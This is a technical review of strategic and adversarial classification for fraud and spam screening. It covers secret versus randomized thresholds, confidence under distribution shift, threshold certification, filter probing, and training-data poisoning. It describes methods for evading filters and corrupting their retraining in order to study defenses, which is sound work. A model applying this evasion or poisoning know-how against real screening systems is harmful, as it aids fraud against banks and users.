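Operators often hide their rules instead, and *Strategic Classification* names fear of gaming as a common reason. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, cite that paper's warning that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often learn them from decisions. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved more generally that if an operator can efficiently learn a rule from examples, an attacker who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently learn it too. The attacker's task is easier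 because the operator's type of model may never fit the truth exactly, but it does fit the operator's own rule. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the type of model and sees decisions on ordinary cases, whereas a real fraudster may see only their own. Secrecy can therefore delay an attacker, but it may not last.

Hiding a threshold also misleads honest people. Suppose the operator in Braverman and Garg's example hides the threshold of 52 and applicants guess that it is 51. Those at 50 raise their scores by one point, those at 51 do nothing, and the operator rejects all of them although they are qualified. A small error has a large effect because people who adjust to a threshold tend to stop right where they think it is.

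Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the *price of opacity*. Hiding the rule changes outcomes only for people whom the published rule would approve and the hidden rule refuses. Some of these refusals are correct, so secrecy can also reduce errors. But errors are certain to increase if the share of people affected is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

They simulated this with 20,222 loan requests from the peer-to-peer lender Prosper, treating the lender's own risk ratings as the truth. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. With small samples, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and even with 4,096 decisions the increase was about 4 points. Applicants who had seen few decisions fared worst. Among those who were creditworthy and approved under the published rule, the hidden rule refused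 about half. One applicant's original details were good enough for a loan, but she saw that nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and was refused too.

The argument against secrecy has limits. The simulated lender sets a high bar because it assumes applicants will know the rule and adjust to it, but then hides the rule from them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who could predict applicants' guesses could take them into account. More importantly for fraud screening, honest cardholders rarely plan their purchases around the bank's model, so they have little to misjudge. The argument is therefore much weaker there than for loans, or for content rules that honest users are trying to follow.

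### Whether the operator will keep randomizing

Randomization can also stop honest people from wasting effort. In Braverman and Garg's example, the operator could approve applicants at 49 with probability one third, those at 50 with probability two thirds, and everyone from 51 up. An extra point then never gains more than it costs, so nobody has a reason to buy one. With one applicant at each result, this rule makes two thirds of a mistake on average. The bar of 52 makes no mistakes, but the applicants at 50 and 51 spend 1 between them, so the random rule is better overall if a mistake also counts as 1. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, the best rule by this measure gives people no reason to change their features.

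The operator will be tempted to abandon the random rule, though, because once nobody is gaming it, the most accurate choice is to approve everyone who scores 50 or more and refuse everyone else. Applicants who expect this will start buying points again. Braverman and Garg therefore consider random rules unstable unless something forces the operator to keep to them.

The marketplace has no such temptation, because its fraudsters never stop stealing. They take each of the higher amounts just often enough that suspending a seller is neither better nor worse for the marketplace than leaving the account open, so it can keep randomizing without an outside commitment. That commitment is needed when randomization ends the gaming altogether.

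Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features instead. If the operator sees only a blurred version of each result, an extra point improves the chance of approval only slightly, even under a fixed cutoff. The operator can't switch to the exact result later, because it never had it. In some of their examples, noise made decisions more accurate and removed a disadvantage for a minority whose costs of gaming differed from the majority's.

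*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best random rule outperforms the best fixed one. It also finds that fitting a reliable random rule takes about as much data as fitting an ordinary rule when nobody games it, so a shortage of data is not a strong argument against randomizing.

### Switching models and changing the rule over time

An operator can also pick at random which model handles each case. Vorobeychik and Li analyzed this for two models. If each handles half of the cases and they disagree on a share Δ of them, an attacker who finds a way past one model will get past the pair with probability 1 − Δ/2. Good models rarely disagree, so switching between them adds little protection. If each is wrong on 2% of cases, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time.

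Vorobeychik and Li find that against an attacker who targets a specific weak spot, the defender's best option is to split decisions evenly between the models, even if one is more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, the defender should usually use only the better model. The marketplace benefits much more from randomization because its thresholds produce different decisions for exactly the amounts that fraudsters want to take.

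Changing the rule over time makes what a fraudster has learned out of date, but the new rule may be easy to find. If the bank picks a new payment limit between $0 and $1,000 every morning, the fraudster can find it again in ten tries. If the limit moves by no more than $50 a day, seven tries are enough. The change helps only if it comes before the fraudster has earned back the cost of the search. Slowing the search also helps, so some platforms delay or hide their responses.

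A new feature may stay effective for longer than a new limit, because the attacker first has to discover that the feature matters. In an example from Dritsoula and colleagues, a network defender initially counts only how often each user visits a valuable server, then also starts to measure how many of the user's connection attempts fail. The defender's payoff rises while attackers are unaware of the new measure and falls once they learn of it. The defender still ends up better off than with one feature, but loses most of the gain.

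### Unequal treatment, explanations and appeals

Random rules treat identical cases differently. Braverman and Garg note that this may be illegal where applicants with identical features must get identical outcomes. If two honest marketplace sellers each withdraw $300, one may lose her account while the other keeps his. The platform can reply that both faced the same 40% risk, which it published in advance.

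An honest seller can still fairly object that her risk of suspension depends on how much someone else could have stolen. Sellers who withdraw $200 and sellers who withdraw $400 are equally likely to be fraudsters, at 3.8%, but the platform suspends 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, only because a $400 theft is more tempting.

When a system adds noise to the features, cases with the same recorded features get the same outcome, which may formally satisfy a rule about equal treatment. But two people with the same true features can still get different results, so anyone who objects to the lottery will probably object to the noise too.

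The objection is weaker if the draw only decides whom an analyst reviews. The platform could send 40% of the sellers who withdraw $300 to an analyst instead of suspending them. If analysts recognized every fraudster, this would deter fraud just as well, and honest sellers would lose some time instead of their accounts. But the platform would have to pay to review 6.8% of its honest sellers. If analysts recognized only half of the fraudsters, the platform would have to double the review rates to 40%, 80% and 120%, the last of which is impossible.

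Explaining decisions weakens a secret rule. Telling a customer that a payment was too large helps honest people, but it also tells a fraudster that payment size matters, and finding a feature that matters is the first step of Lowd and Meek's method. A successful appeal reveals more about the rule. Explanations don't weaken a published random rule, because it doesn't rely on fraudsters being ignorant of the probabilities.

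The explanation will still disappoint its recipient. A truthful one would tell a suspended seller that her withdrawals put her in a group with a 40% risk and that a random draw then selected her for suspension. An appeal can't show that the draw was mistaken, so it has to consider whether she is actually a fraudster, which requires evidence that the threshold didn't use. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* acknowledges that existing regulations may limit random rules, and suggests that regulators may have to rethink those regulations to find a compromise between operators and the people they classify.

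Fast appeals could also lead to more wrongful suspensions by reducing the cost of each one. In the marketplace example, the platform suspends more honest sellers when that cost falls from $20 to $4.

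## Experiments on confidence and abstention under distribution shift

If models became less confident on unfamiliar cases, a threshold would still offer some protection when cases change, because the unfamiliar ones would be sent for review. Researchers test whether confidence falls by training a model on one set of cases, altering new cases in a known way, and comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right.

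An early experiment of this kind, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), examined temperature scaling among other methods. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out cases. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), the method worked on data like the training data but often failed under even moderate shift.

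### Confidence on degraded images

Lehmann and colleagues ran their own test on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each with clean images from four datasets. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell as follows:

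| | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. The usual measure of this gap is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This error was below 0.04 on average for clean images. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 for the best encoder to 0.82 for the worst, and almost all the models were overconfident.

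Software that acts automatically when confidence is above 0.9 would have acted on some of these errors. Lehmann and colleagues counted the errors above that confidence, but only among the half of the images that corruption had moved furthest in the encoder's representation. These errors made up about 14% of all test images for encoders trained on satellite imagery and about 6% for encoders trained on ordinary photographs.

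The standard repairs didn't help much. Neither temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, nor averaging five classifiers could offset the damage. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images didn't work either, because the rank correlation between calibration on clean images and under moderate cloud was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

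Lehmann and colleagues also let the models defer their least confident predictions, and concluded that this can't solve the problem of confidently wrong predictions. Part of the reason is that errors can far outnumber deferrals. If a model deferred 10% of its cases and all of them were errors, its accuracy on the rest would rise from 84% to 93% on clean images, but only from 15% to 17% under the heaviest cloud. An operator who sends a fixed share of cases to review therefore can't keep accuracy high under a large shift, however well the model ranks its cases. A fixed confidence cutoff could prevent most automatic errors by deferring nearly every case, but only if confidence fell as sharply as accuracy.

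The heaviest cloud is an extreme test, since it covers the whole image and a human analyst might do no better. Motion blur is probably closer to the gradual changes that most operators face, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had a calibration error below 0.2 at severity 3.

### Actual and ideal abstention

When accuracy falls, a selective model gets worse even if it still knows which of its answers to doubt. Rabanser and Papernot separate these two problems by comparing each model with an ideal version of itself that makes the same predictions but answers all the cases it gets right before any it gets wrong. If the model is right on a share *a* of all cases, the ideal accuracy at coverage *c* is:

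- 1 if *c* is at most *a*
- *a*/*c* if *c* is greater than *a*

A model that is right 80% of the time could ideally answer 80% of cases without an error, or 90% of them with 89% accuracy. The *selective classification gap* is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the model's actual accuracy. The gap widens when errors are mixed in with correct answers at the same levels of confidence. A shift that cuts the model's accuracy to 60% doesn't widen the gap by itself, because the ideal falls too.

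Rabanser and Papernot measured how far a model's accuracy fell below the ideal on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, which they sheared, rotated and moved, and on small photographs with increasing digital corruption. They also used a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. The gap widened as the shift grew stronger, and abstaining no longer left the model with the easy cases.

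Part of that gap would remain even if the model ranked its answers as well as possible. The ideal assumes that a score could, in principle, separate every right answer from every wrong one. If corruption makes a photograph unrecognizable, the model can only guess, and no score could predict which guesses will be right. Rabanser and Papernot treat such noise as a separate part of the gap that no better model can remove.

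### How to certify a threshold

An operator who picks the cutoff that looked best on old cases may simply have been lucky with those cases. *Learn-then-Test*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, guards against this. Suppose a bank wants at most 10% of its automatically blocked payments to be good, and accepts a 5% risk of approving a cutoff that misses this target. The version that recent studies use goes as follows:

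1. Fix the model and list the candidate cutoffs from strictest to loosest, for example 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and so on. Any cases that helped to choose them can't be used again.
2. Draw a fresh random sample of payments and find out which are fraudulent.
3. At the strictest cutoff, count the sampled payments that the system would block (*n*) and the good ones among them (*E*).
4. Calculate the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*. This is the error rate at which a count of *E* or fewer errors in *n* payments would have exactly a 5% chance of occurring. At any higher error rate, such a low count would be even less likely.
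5. If the bound is no more than 10%, the cutoff passes and the next one gets the same test. At the first failure, stop and use the last cutoff that passed. If none passes, the system blocks nothing automatically.

In step 4, the bank can equally ask how likely the observed count would be if the true error rate were exactly 10%:

pass if P(at most *E* errors in *n* cases, at an error rate of 10%) ≤ 5%

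With 29 blocked payments and no errors, that probability is 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7%, so the cutoff passes. With 28 blocked payments and no errors, it is 5.2%, so the cutoff fails. With 179 blocked payments, the cutoff passes if at most 11 of them are good.

Because the bank tests the cutoffs in a fixed order, testing many of them doesn't raise the risk that a bad one passes by chance, as it usually would. The bank can end up with a cutoff that misses the target only if the strictest such cutoff on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A bank that wants separate certificates for several groups of payments must divide the 5% among them.

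The guarantee depends on the sampled and future payments being *exchangeable*, which holds if both are independent random draws from one unchanging population. The Clopper–Pearson bound limits the error rate only in the population that supplied the sample, so the bank has to assume that next month's payments come from that population too. After a shift, the guarantee still holds for the old payments but no longer covers the new ones.

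Covariate shift can invalidate a certificate even though it leaves the risk of each kind of payment unchanged. If more of the blocked payments score 0.91 and fewer score 0.99, a larger share of them will be legitimate.

### How many labels a certificate takes

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a threshold that really meets its target will pass the test. The table shows how many labelled cases above the cutoff each group needs for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision, with a 5% risk of any false certificate.

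| Groups with their own certificate | True error rate | Labelled cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups only slightly increases the number of labels needed per group, although 50 groups with 450 labels each still require 22,500 labels. The margin between the true error rate and the target has a much larger effect. Error rates of 5% and 9% both meet the 10% target, but the operator needs about 30 times as many labels to show this at 9%. A shift can therefore leave the error rate within the target but so close to it that the threshold is practically impossible to certify.

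The approving band needs even more labels because fraud there is rare. In the running example, about 0.05% of automatically approved payments are fraudulent. To certify that the share is no more than 0.1%, the bank would need roughly 20,000 labelled approvals by the same calculation, as many payments as its analysts review in a day.

How much can be automated under a strict precision target depends on the model. In one experiment by Priye and colleagues, a simple comment-moderation model could handle 97% of comments automatically at a certified precision of 90%. The share fell to 85% when each of five groups of comments had its own certificate. A language model that chose which software tool to call could act alone on 79% of requests at 80% precision, but on only 17% at 90%.

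Operators who are short of labels can merge groups. In simulations, a planner given every group's true error rate certified 15.7 percentage points more of the traffic than a rule that balanced the number of labels per group. When the planner estimated the error rates from data, the average gain shrank to 0.5 points. Merging also hides differences between groups, so Priye and colleagues advise keeping groups separate where the law or fairness requires it.

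### Repairing a certificate after a shift

Priye and colleagues then changed the mix of cases after certification. They used a dataset of user requests that a model sorts by intent, including *out-of-scope* requests, which match none of the known intents. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original data. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, precision under the old thresholds was 75.3%, below the target of 90%.

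This is a label shift, so reweighting the old data can correct for it. If the operator knows the new share of out-of-scope requests, they can discard in-scope examples at random until out-of-scope requests make up 30% of the sample, then certify new thresholds on it. This raised precision to 93.5%, but the model then handled only 45.5% of requests on its own, partly because matching a 30% share this way leaves only about a fifth of the original sample.

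A real operator has to estimate the new mix. Priye and colleagues did this with a second model trained to tell old requests from new ones. Coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target. A certificate based on estimated weights can therefore fail even when the operator has correctly identified the type of shift.

Concept shift was harder to repair. The researchers simulated it by turning a share of the model's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting can't correct this because the new requests look the same as the old ones, so every weight is 1. With 5% of these answers changed, new labels brought precision back to 91.3%, but coverage fell by about half, to 51.7%.

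When 10% of these answers were changed, no run produced a certificate, as expected from the design. If a tenth of the most confident answers are wrong, a stricter cutoff still selects from that same group, so no cutoff can safely meet a 10% limit. More labels for the old score would only confirm this.

Small concept shifts also take a long time to detect. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and looked for changes at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 monitoring probes, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time, so the system would usually have kept acting on the damaged scores during that period.

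### Certified thresholds on language-model decisions

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on language models that pick one option from a list, such as the topic of a news article or the purpose of a bank customer's message. They used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the answered cases and accepted a 10% risk of a false certificate.

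The researchers certified thresholds on the models' training tasks and two other tasks, then applied them to nine shifted test sets. These sets had new subjects, many more options, a different mix of correct answers, or reordered or reworded options. The researchers trained each model three times, which gave 27 tests per model.

The experiments compared two scores. One was the probability of the model's preferred option. The other was a learned estimate of the chance of error, based on several signals, including that probability, its lead over the runner-up and the number of options. The table also includes *conformal prediction sets*, another common method, which builds a list of options designed to include the right one 90% of the time. The model answers only if the list has a single entry.

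| Method | Model | Tests above 10% error, of 27 | Average coverage | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified | 0.6B | 15 | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| | 4B | 5 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Learned score, certified | 0.6B | 5 | 37.9% | 6.4% |
| | 4B | 3 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 0.6B | 14 | 53.6% | 24.5% |
| | 4B | 9 | 73.8% | 12.1% |

Conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers, did badly partly because their guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time overall can still miss it more than 10% of the time when they have only one entry.

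The two certified scores differ for another reason, since they ranked cases almost equally well and the learned score was hardly better at picking out errors. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single cutoff on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. A probability of 0.8 may not mean the same thing with four options as with 77. A payment cutoff that covers several countries or products could have the same problem.

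Saeed and colleagues also built a larger system that used a stricter threshold for inputs that looked unfamiliar. It exceeded the error target in 4 and 6 tests, no better overall than the simpler learned score. Applying the stricter of two certified thresholds to every input did best, exceeding the target in 3 and 2 tests. They noticed this only after looking at the results, so they say it needs confirmation on other shifts.

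Counting violations can make a useless system look safe. With a 5% target, the larger model had no violations, but the procedure usually failed to certify any threshold. It answered 0% of the shifted cases with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one. In one run, a looser threshold would have passed, but the procedure never tested it because the strictest threshold had failed on a handful of cases.

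On some test sets, no threshold could have kept errors low. On customer messages with 77 possible purposes and financial tweets with 20 possible topics, the smaller model got 30% to 60% wrong even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident in. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the 4-billion-parameter model using the learned score abstained only 17% of the time. A check for unfamiliar text caught none of these cases because only the options had changed.

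### Alarms and new labels

An alarm might detect a shift that the cutoff can't react to. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 normal cases followed by 200 cases from a shifted source. Detectors that monitored the model's confidence or the content of the inputs caught nearly all changes of subject, usually within a few dozen cases. They caught at most 1% of label shifts, because each case still looked normal and the model was as confident as before.

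A test on the predicted labels compares how often the model chose each option in the last 50 decisions with how often it did before. The test caught 95% of label shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. When only half of the later cases came from the shifted source, detection fell to 80% with the smaller model and 86% with the larger one. The test also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% it was set to allow.

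These shifts were large, with some kinds of news article 10 or 100 times as common as others. A change in fraud from 1% to 0.2% of payments would alter only a small fraction of the decisions, and a window of 50 would usually contain no blocked payments. Like the flag rate, the test can't distinguish evasion from a real decline in fraud.

After an alarm, the system switched to its stricter threshold, with mixed results. On exam questions from many academic subjects, the share of streams with more than 10% errors fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On a set of requests that included many out-of-scope ones, that share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, because the stricter threshold cut coverage from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer.

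New labels helped, but they did not always produce a useful threshold. After retraining the models on new tasks, Saeed and colleagues certified a threshold for each task with 160 labelled cases. This worked well on the out-of-scope requests, where the smaller model answered 44.5% of cases with a 4.5% error rate and the larger model answered 67% with a 3.5% error rate. On the financial tweets, the two models answered only 1.2% and 7.3% of cases, with error rates of 40% and 27%. Those error rates are very uncertain because they come from about 5 and 22 answers, but a threshold that allows so few answers is of little use to an operator whatever its error rate.

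### From benchmarks to live traffic

The researchers chose the size and type of shift in these experiments, so the results show how a given shift affects a threshold but not how often such shifts occur. The violation rate of 11% to 19% (three to five of 27 tests) is therefore not an estimate of how often a live threshold will fail. The tests also share cases between training runs, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent trials.

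Most of the shifts were artificial. Lehmann and colleagues describe their simulated clouds and blur as approximations of real conditions. Priye and colleagues created concept shift by relabelling outcomes. Real changes rarely come one at a time. For example, a bank may see more gift-card purchases, more fraud and a new scam in the same month.

Benchmarks also come with a label for every case, so researchers can recertify a threshold right away. A bank that waits 30 days for labels would be recertifying it on last month's payments, and the population may have changed again by the time the threshold goes live.

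The altered cases in these experiments don't respond to the threshold. A cloud covers the same part of an image wherever the threshold is set, but fraudsters adapt to it. A new certificate can therefore be valid for the payments the bank sampled and become invalid because the bank started using it.

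## Experiments on probing filters and corrupting their retraining

Spammers can disguise a message by adding words that are common in legitimate email. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many words this takes, and how much it helps spammers to see which test messages get through.

The experiments used two kinds of linear filter, both trained on Hotmail messages and both giving every word a weight. A naive Bayes filter sets each weight separately, based on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. A maximum entropy filter sets all the weights together to classify the training messages as well as possible. When the thresholds were set so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

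A spammer without feedback has to guess which words will help. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in other English texts but rare in spam worked much better. The table gives the estimated number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through the filter.

| Test messages sent | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
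|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 words | 9 words |

The figures without feedback assume that the spammer happens to pick the best source of words. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735 words from them, compared with 149 from the best source.

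When spammers could get feedback from the filters, the more accurate filter became the easier one to beat, because it gave a few words very large weights. Limiting the size of those weights forced spammers to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Both filters also became more vulnerable when Lowd and Meek briefly tried a threshold that blocked only 5% of legitimate email.

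In a preliminary test, retraining restored two filters to blocking nearly as much spam as they had before an attack. When the simulated spammers added words found with the search that needed fewer queries, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. The researchers then retrained both filters on data that included 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam was disguised in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight.

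In that test, the filters got correct labels immediately, and the spammers didn't look for new words afterwards. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can search. *NetGuise* (2026) tested network-traffic classifiers while letting both sides keep adapting. Each round of retraining recovered less than the one before and increased the risk of blocking legitimate traffic.

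### Randomized answers and repeated queries

If a filter sometimes gives a wrong answer on purpose, a spammer can't rely on a single test but can repeat it and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time and the majority of 15 is right 99.6% of the time. For this reason, Lowd and Meek doubted that noisy answers would work, and they pointed out that the deliberate mistakes also affect ordinary email.

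*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) tested a randomized defense on five small datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. The defense combined 50 models, each using a random half of the features. If 80% of the models voted to approve a case, the system approved it with 80% probability. Its answers were therefore fairly consistent for clear cases but unpredictable for doubtful ones.

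The simulated attacker looked for any case the system would approve. Without randomization, about 97% of the attack cases passed. Randomization reduced the attacker's success rate by 22.9% on average. An attacker who sent every probe five times, and trusted only those that passed every time, recovered 16.7%. That left the success rate within 5.1% of its level against the same models without randomization.

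Repeating a query also gave the attacker information that a single answer from a fixed filter would not. The answers varied most where the models disagreed, so the cases that passed every time looked the most like legitimate ones. Attacks based on these cases would be harder to detect.

Sethi and colleagues proposed leaving half of the features out of the model that answers, so that probing can't reveal their importance. On the phishing data, 99% of attacks still succeeded. But a separate set of models that used all the features gave inconclusive results for about 56% of the successful attacks, up from 19%, which gave the operator a better chance of noticing them. The approach also reduced accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%.

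In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) considered randomization for image classifiers that report scores as well as answers. An attacker can alter an image little by little, keeping the changes that reduce the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. The defense doesn't change the answer but distorts the reported lead. When the true lead shrinks, the reported lead sometimes shrinks and sometimes grows, so the attacker can't tell which changes are helping.

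Fu and colleagues recommend a version in which the true lead determines which distortion applies, so the same image always gets the same score. They also describe a version that chooses the distortion at random, which is easier to analyze mathematically. They rejected it for actual use because an attacker who knows about it can repeat a query until both scores have appeared, then follow the higher one, which always moves in the same direction as the true lead. They say that seeing both scores takes five queries on average when the distortions are equally likely. The correct figure is three, one to see the first score and an average of two more to see the other, so the random version is even weaker than they thought.

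Their main experiments would not have revealed this weakness, because none of the four attack strategies they tried repeated queries to expose the randomness. Under the most damaging strategy, the accuracy of the two versions differed by less than one percentage point. The recommended version also has limited relevance to fraud screening. It never changes a decision, so it does nothing against an attacker who sees only whether a payment went through.

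*ADS-C* (2026), which is about the copying of models, also uses a fixed distortion for each input instead of new randomness for every query. Any wrong answers therefore stay wrong, so in a payment system, an honest payment that was wrongly declined would be declined again every time the customer retried it.

Repeating queries also has a drawback for the attacker. In another test on copying models, *CREDIT* (2026) gave the attacker a fixed number of queries. When the attacker repeated some of them, it could send fewer different ones, and the copy got worse.

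The fraudster in the marketplace example would incur a penalty at every detection, whereas the simulated attackers in these experiments could fail without penalty as often as their query limit allowed.

### What a probe costs

To test a spam filter, a spammer needs an account that the filter protects and has to check where each message ends up. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but think that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. At one result a day, 3,000 tests in a row would take more than eight years, but a spammer can shorten the wait by sending many of them at once. However, a sudden batch of near-identical messages is easier to spot, and the provider can close the accounts involved.

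An attacker who can practice on substitute detectors needs fewer queries to the real one. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained an attack against substitute Android malware detectors, and the attack then evaded the real targets 96.6% of the time with an average of 3.6 queries per sample. This was the attacker's best case, in which the substitutes had the same design as the targets.

In card fraud, every probe of the filter is also an attempted theft. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a fraudster who uses a different stolen card for each payment and learns from every approval or refusal. A refusal also blocks the card, so the fraudster has to start making money before finishing the search for payments that the filter will approve.

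The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that passed in one set of tests on synthetic data. The fraudster could choose details such as the amount, but didn't know the history of the card or of the shop's terminal.

| Type of fraud model | First 300 payments | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |

The fraudster would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts against the neural network. Against the random forest, which combines many decision trees, the fraudster would lose about 228 and learn very little from them. Ordinary testing would have missed this difference, since each model caught just over 80% of the usual frauds in the test data.

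The random forest did worse on real card payments from 2013. Across 4,000 attempts, between 64% and 91% of the frauds passed, depending on how many features the fraudster could control or see. Lunghi and colleagues had to choose those features at random because most features in the dataset are anonymized. In all these tests, half the payments were fraudulent, and the bank never updated its model or reacted to a run of refusals. The results are therefore better evidence of which model resists probing than of how much fraud would get through at a bank.

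Real card fraudsters would also find it harder to average out random answers. They can't send exactly the same payment twice, because the first attempt becomes part of the card's history, and they may lose the card if the payment is refused.

How vulnerable a model appears can depend heavily on the rules of the test. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict loan defaults against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. When they let the attack change any field and then discarded impossible records, such as loans with the wrong monthly payment, only 3.7 successful evasions remained on average, which would make a bank think its model was nearly immune. When the attack kept records valid from the start and changed only fields that a borrower can influence, the average was 2,832.3.

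Realistic limits on an attack don't always help the attacker. On a dataset of online payments, requiring valid records also increased the number of usable evasions, but restricting the attack to fields a fraudster controls suppressed them. Of the defenses Zeng and colleagues tested, including simulated attacks in the training data worked best. This is similar to retraining a filter on disguised spam before spammers send it.

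### Poisoning the training data

Frequent retraining gives attackers a second way to manipulate a filter, because they can send cases that it will learn from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied this in SpamBayes, a free spam filter with two thresholds. By default, it delivers messages that score up to 0.15, treats those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest as unsure.

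One attack targets an organization that retrains its spam filter regularly, for example every week, on the email it receives. The attackers send spam containing a large vocabulary of ordinary words. The organization correctly labels these messages as spam, so the retrained filter starts to associate the ordinary words with spam. The attackers want the filter to misclassify so much legitimate email that people turn it off, and they don't need these messages to be delivered.

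Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000, about 1% of the total, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. The added messages were very long, which made the attack less subtle. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original email together.

A narrower version of the attack targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Attackers who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed its classification in 60% of cases. The test used 300 attack messages against a training set of 5,000 and covered only 20 targets.

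Nelson and colleagues tried two defenses. One trains a small filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if it makes the filter much worse at recognizing legitimate email. In a small test, this defense caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack, because that attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet and may leave the results on existing email unchanged.

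The other defense moves the two thresholds after each retraining. An attack that raises the scores of spam and legitimate email alike might leave their order intact, so new thresholds could separate them again. With the new thresholds, the filter stopped classifying legitimate email as spam and marked only a moderate share of it as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training data. A fraud system that did this would send nearly all fraud to the analysts, who would quickly run out of time.

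How long the damage lasts depends on whether the operator keeps old training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models with a fixed training set. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that one corrupted example can do harm repeatedly in systems that store old examples and reuse them at every update. Both can be right, because the effect of bad data fades if new data replaces it but not if the system keeps learning from it.

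In the SpamBayes experiments, the filter always learned from the attack messages as spam. Nelson and colleagues note that if it learned from some of them as legitimate email, attackers could also get spam into people's inboxes. Payment systems face a similar risk whenever a fraud goes unreported. A bank that retrains every week but waits 30 days for chargebacks must either leave out the most recent month or treat that month's undisputed payments as good. If it treats them as good, the model learns that the latest disguised frauds are safe, even if the fraudsters never meant to influence its training.

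## Detecting a change in scores without labels

A bank that waits 30 days for chargebacks still has its transaction scores immediately. Without labels, it can compare today's scores with scores from a period when the threshold worked well. If the two distributions differ, it can investigate. The bank has to decide how large a difference justifies an alarm, and a serious change in fraud may change the scores only slightly.

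### The population stability index

Lenders usually make this comparison with the *population stability index*, or PSI. The operator divides the scores into bins and finds the share of cases in each bin, both in the reference period (*q*) and now (*p*). Then:

PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different bins can't cancel out. Suppose two of ten bins each held 10% of the cases and now hold 5% and 15%, while the other eight are unchanged. The first adds 0.035 and the second 0.020, for a PSI of 0.055.

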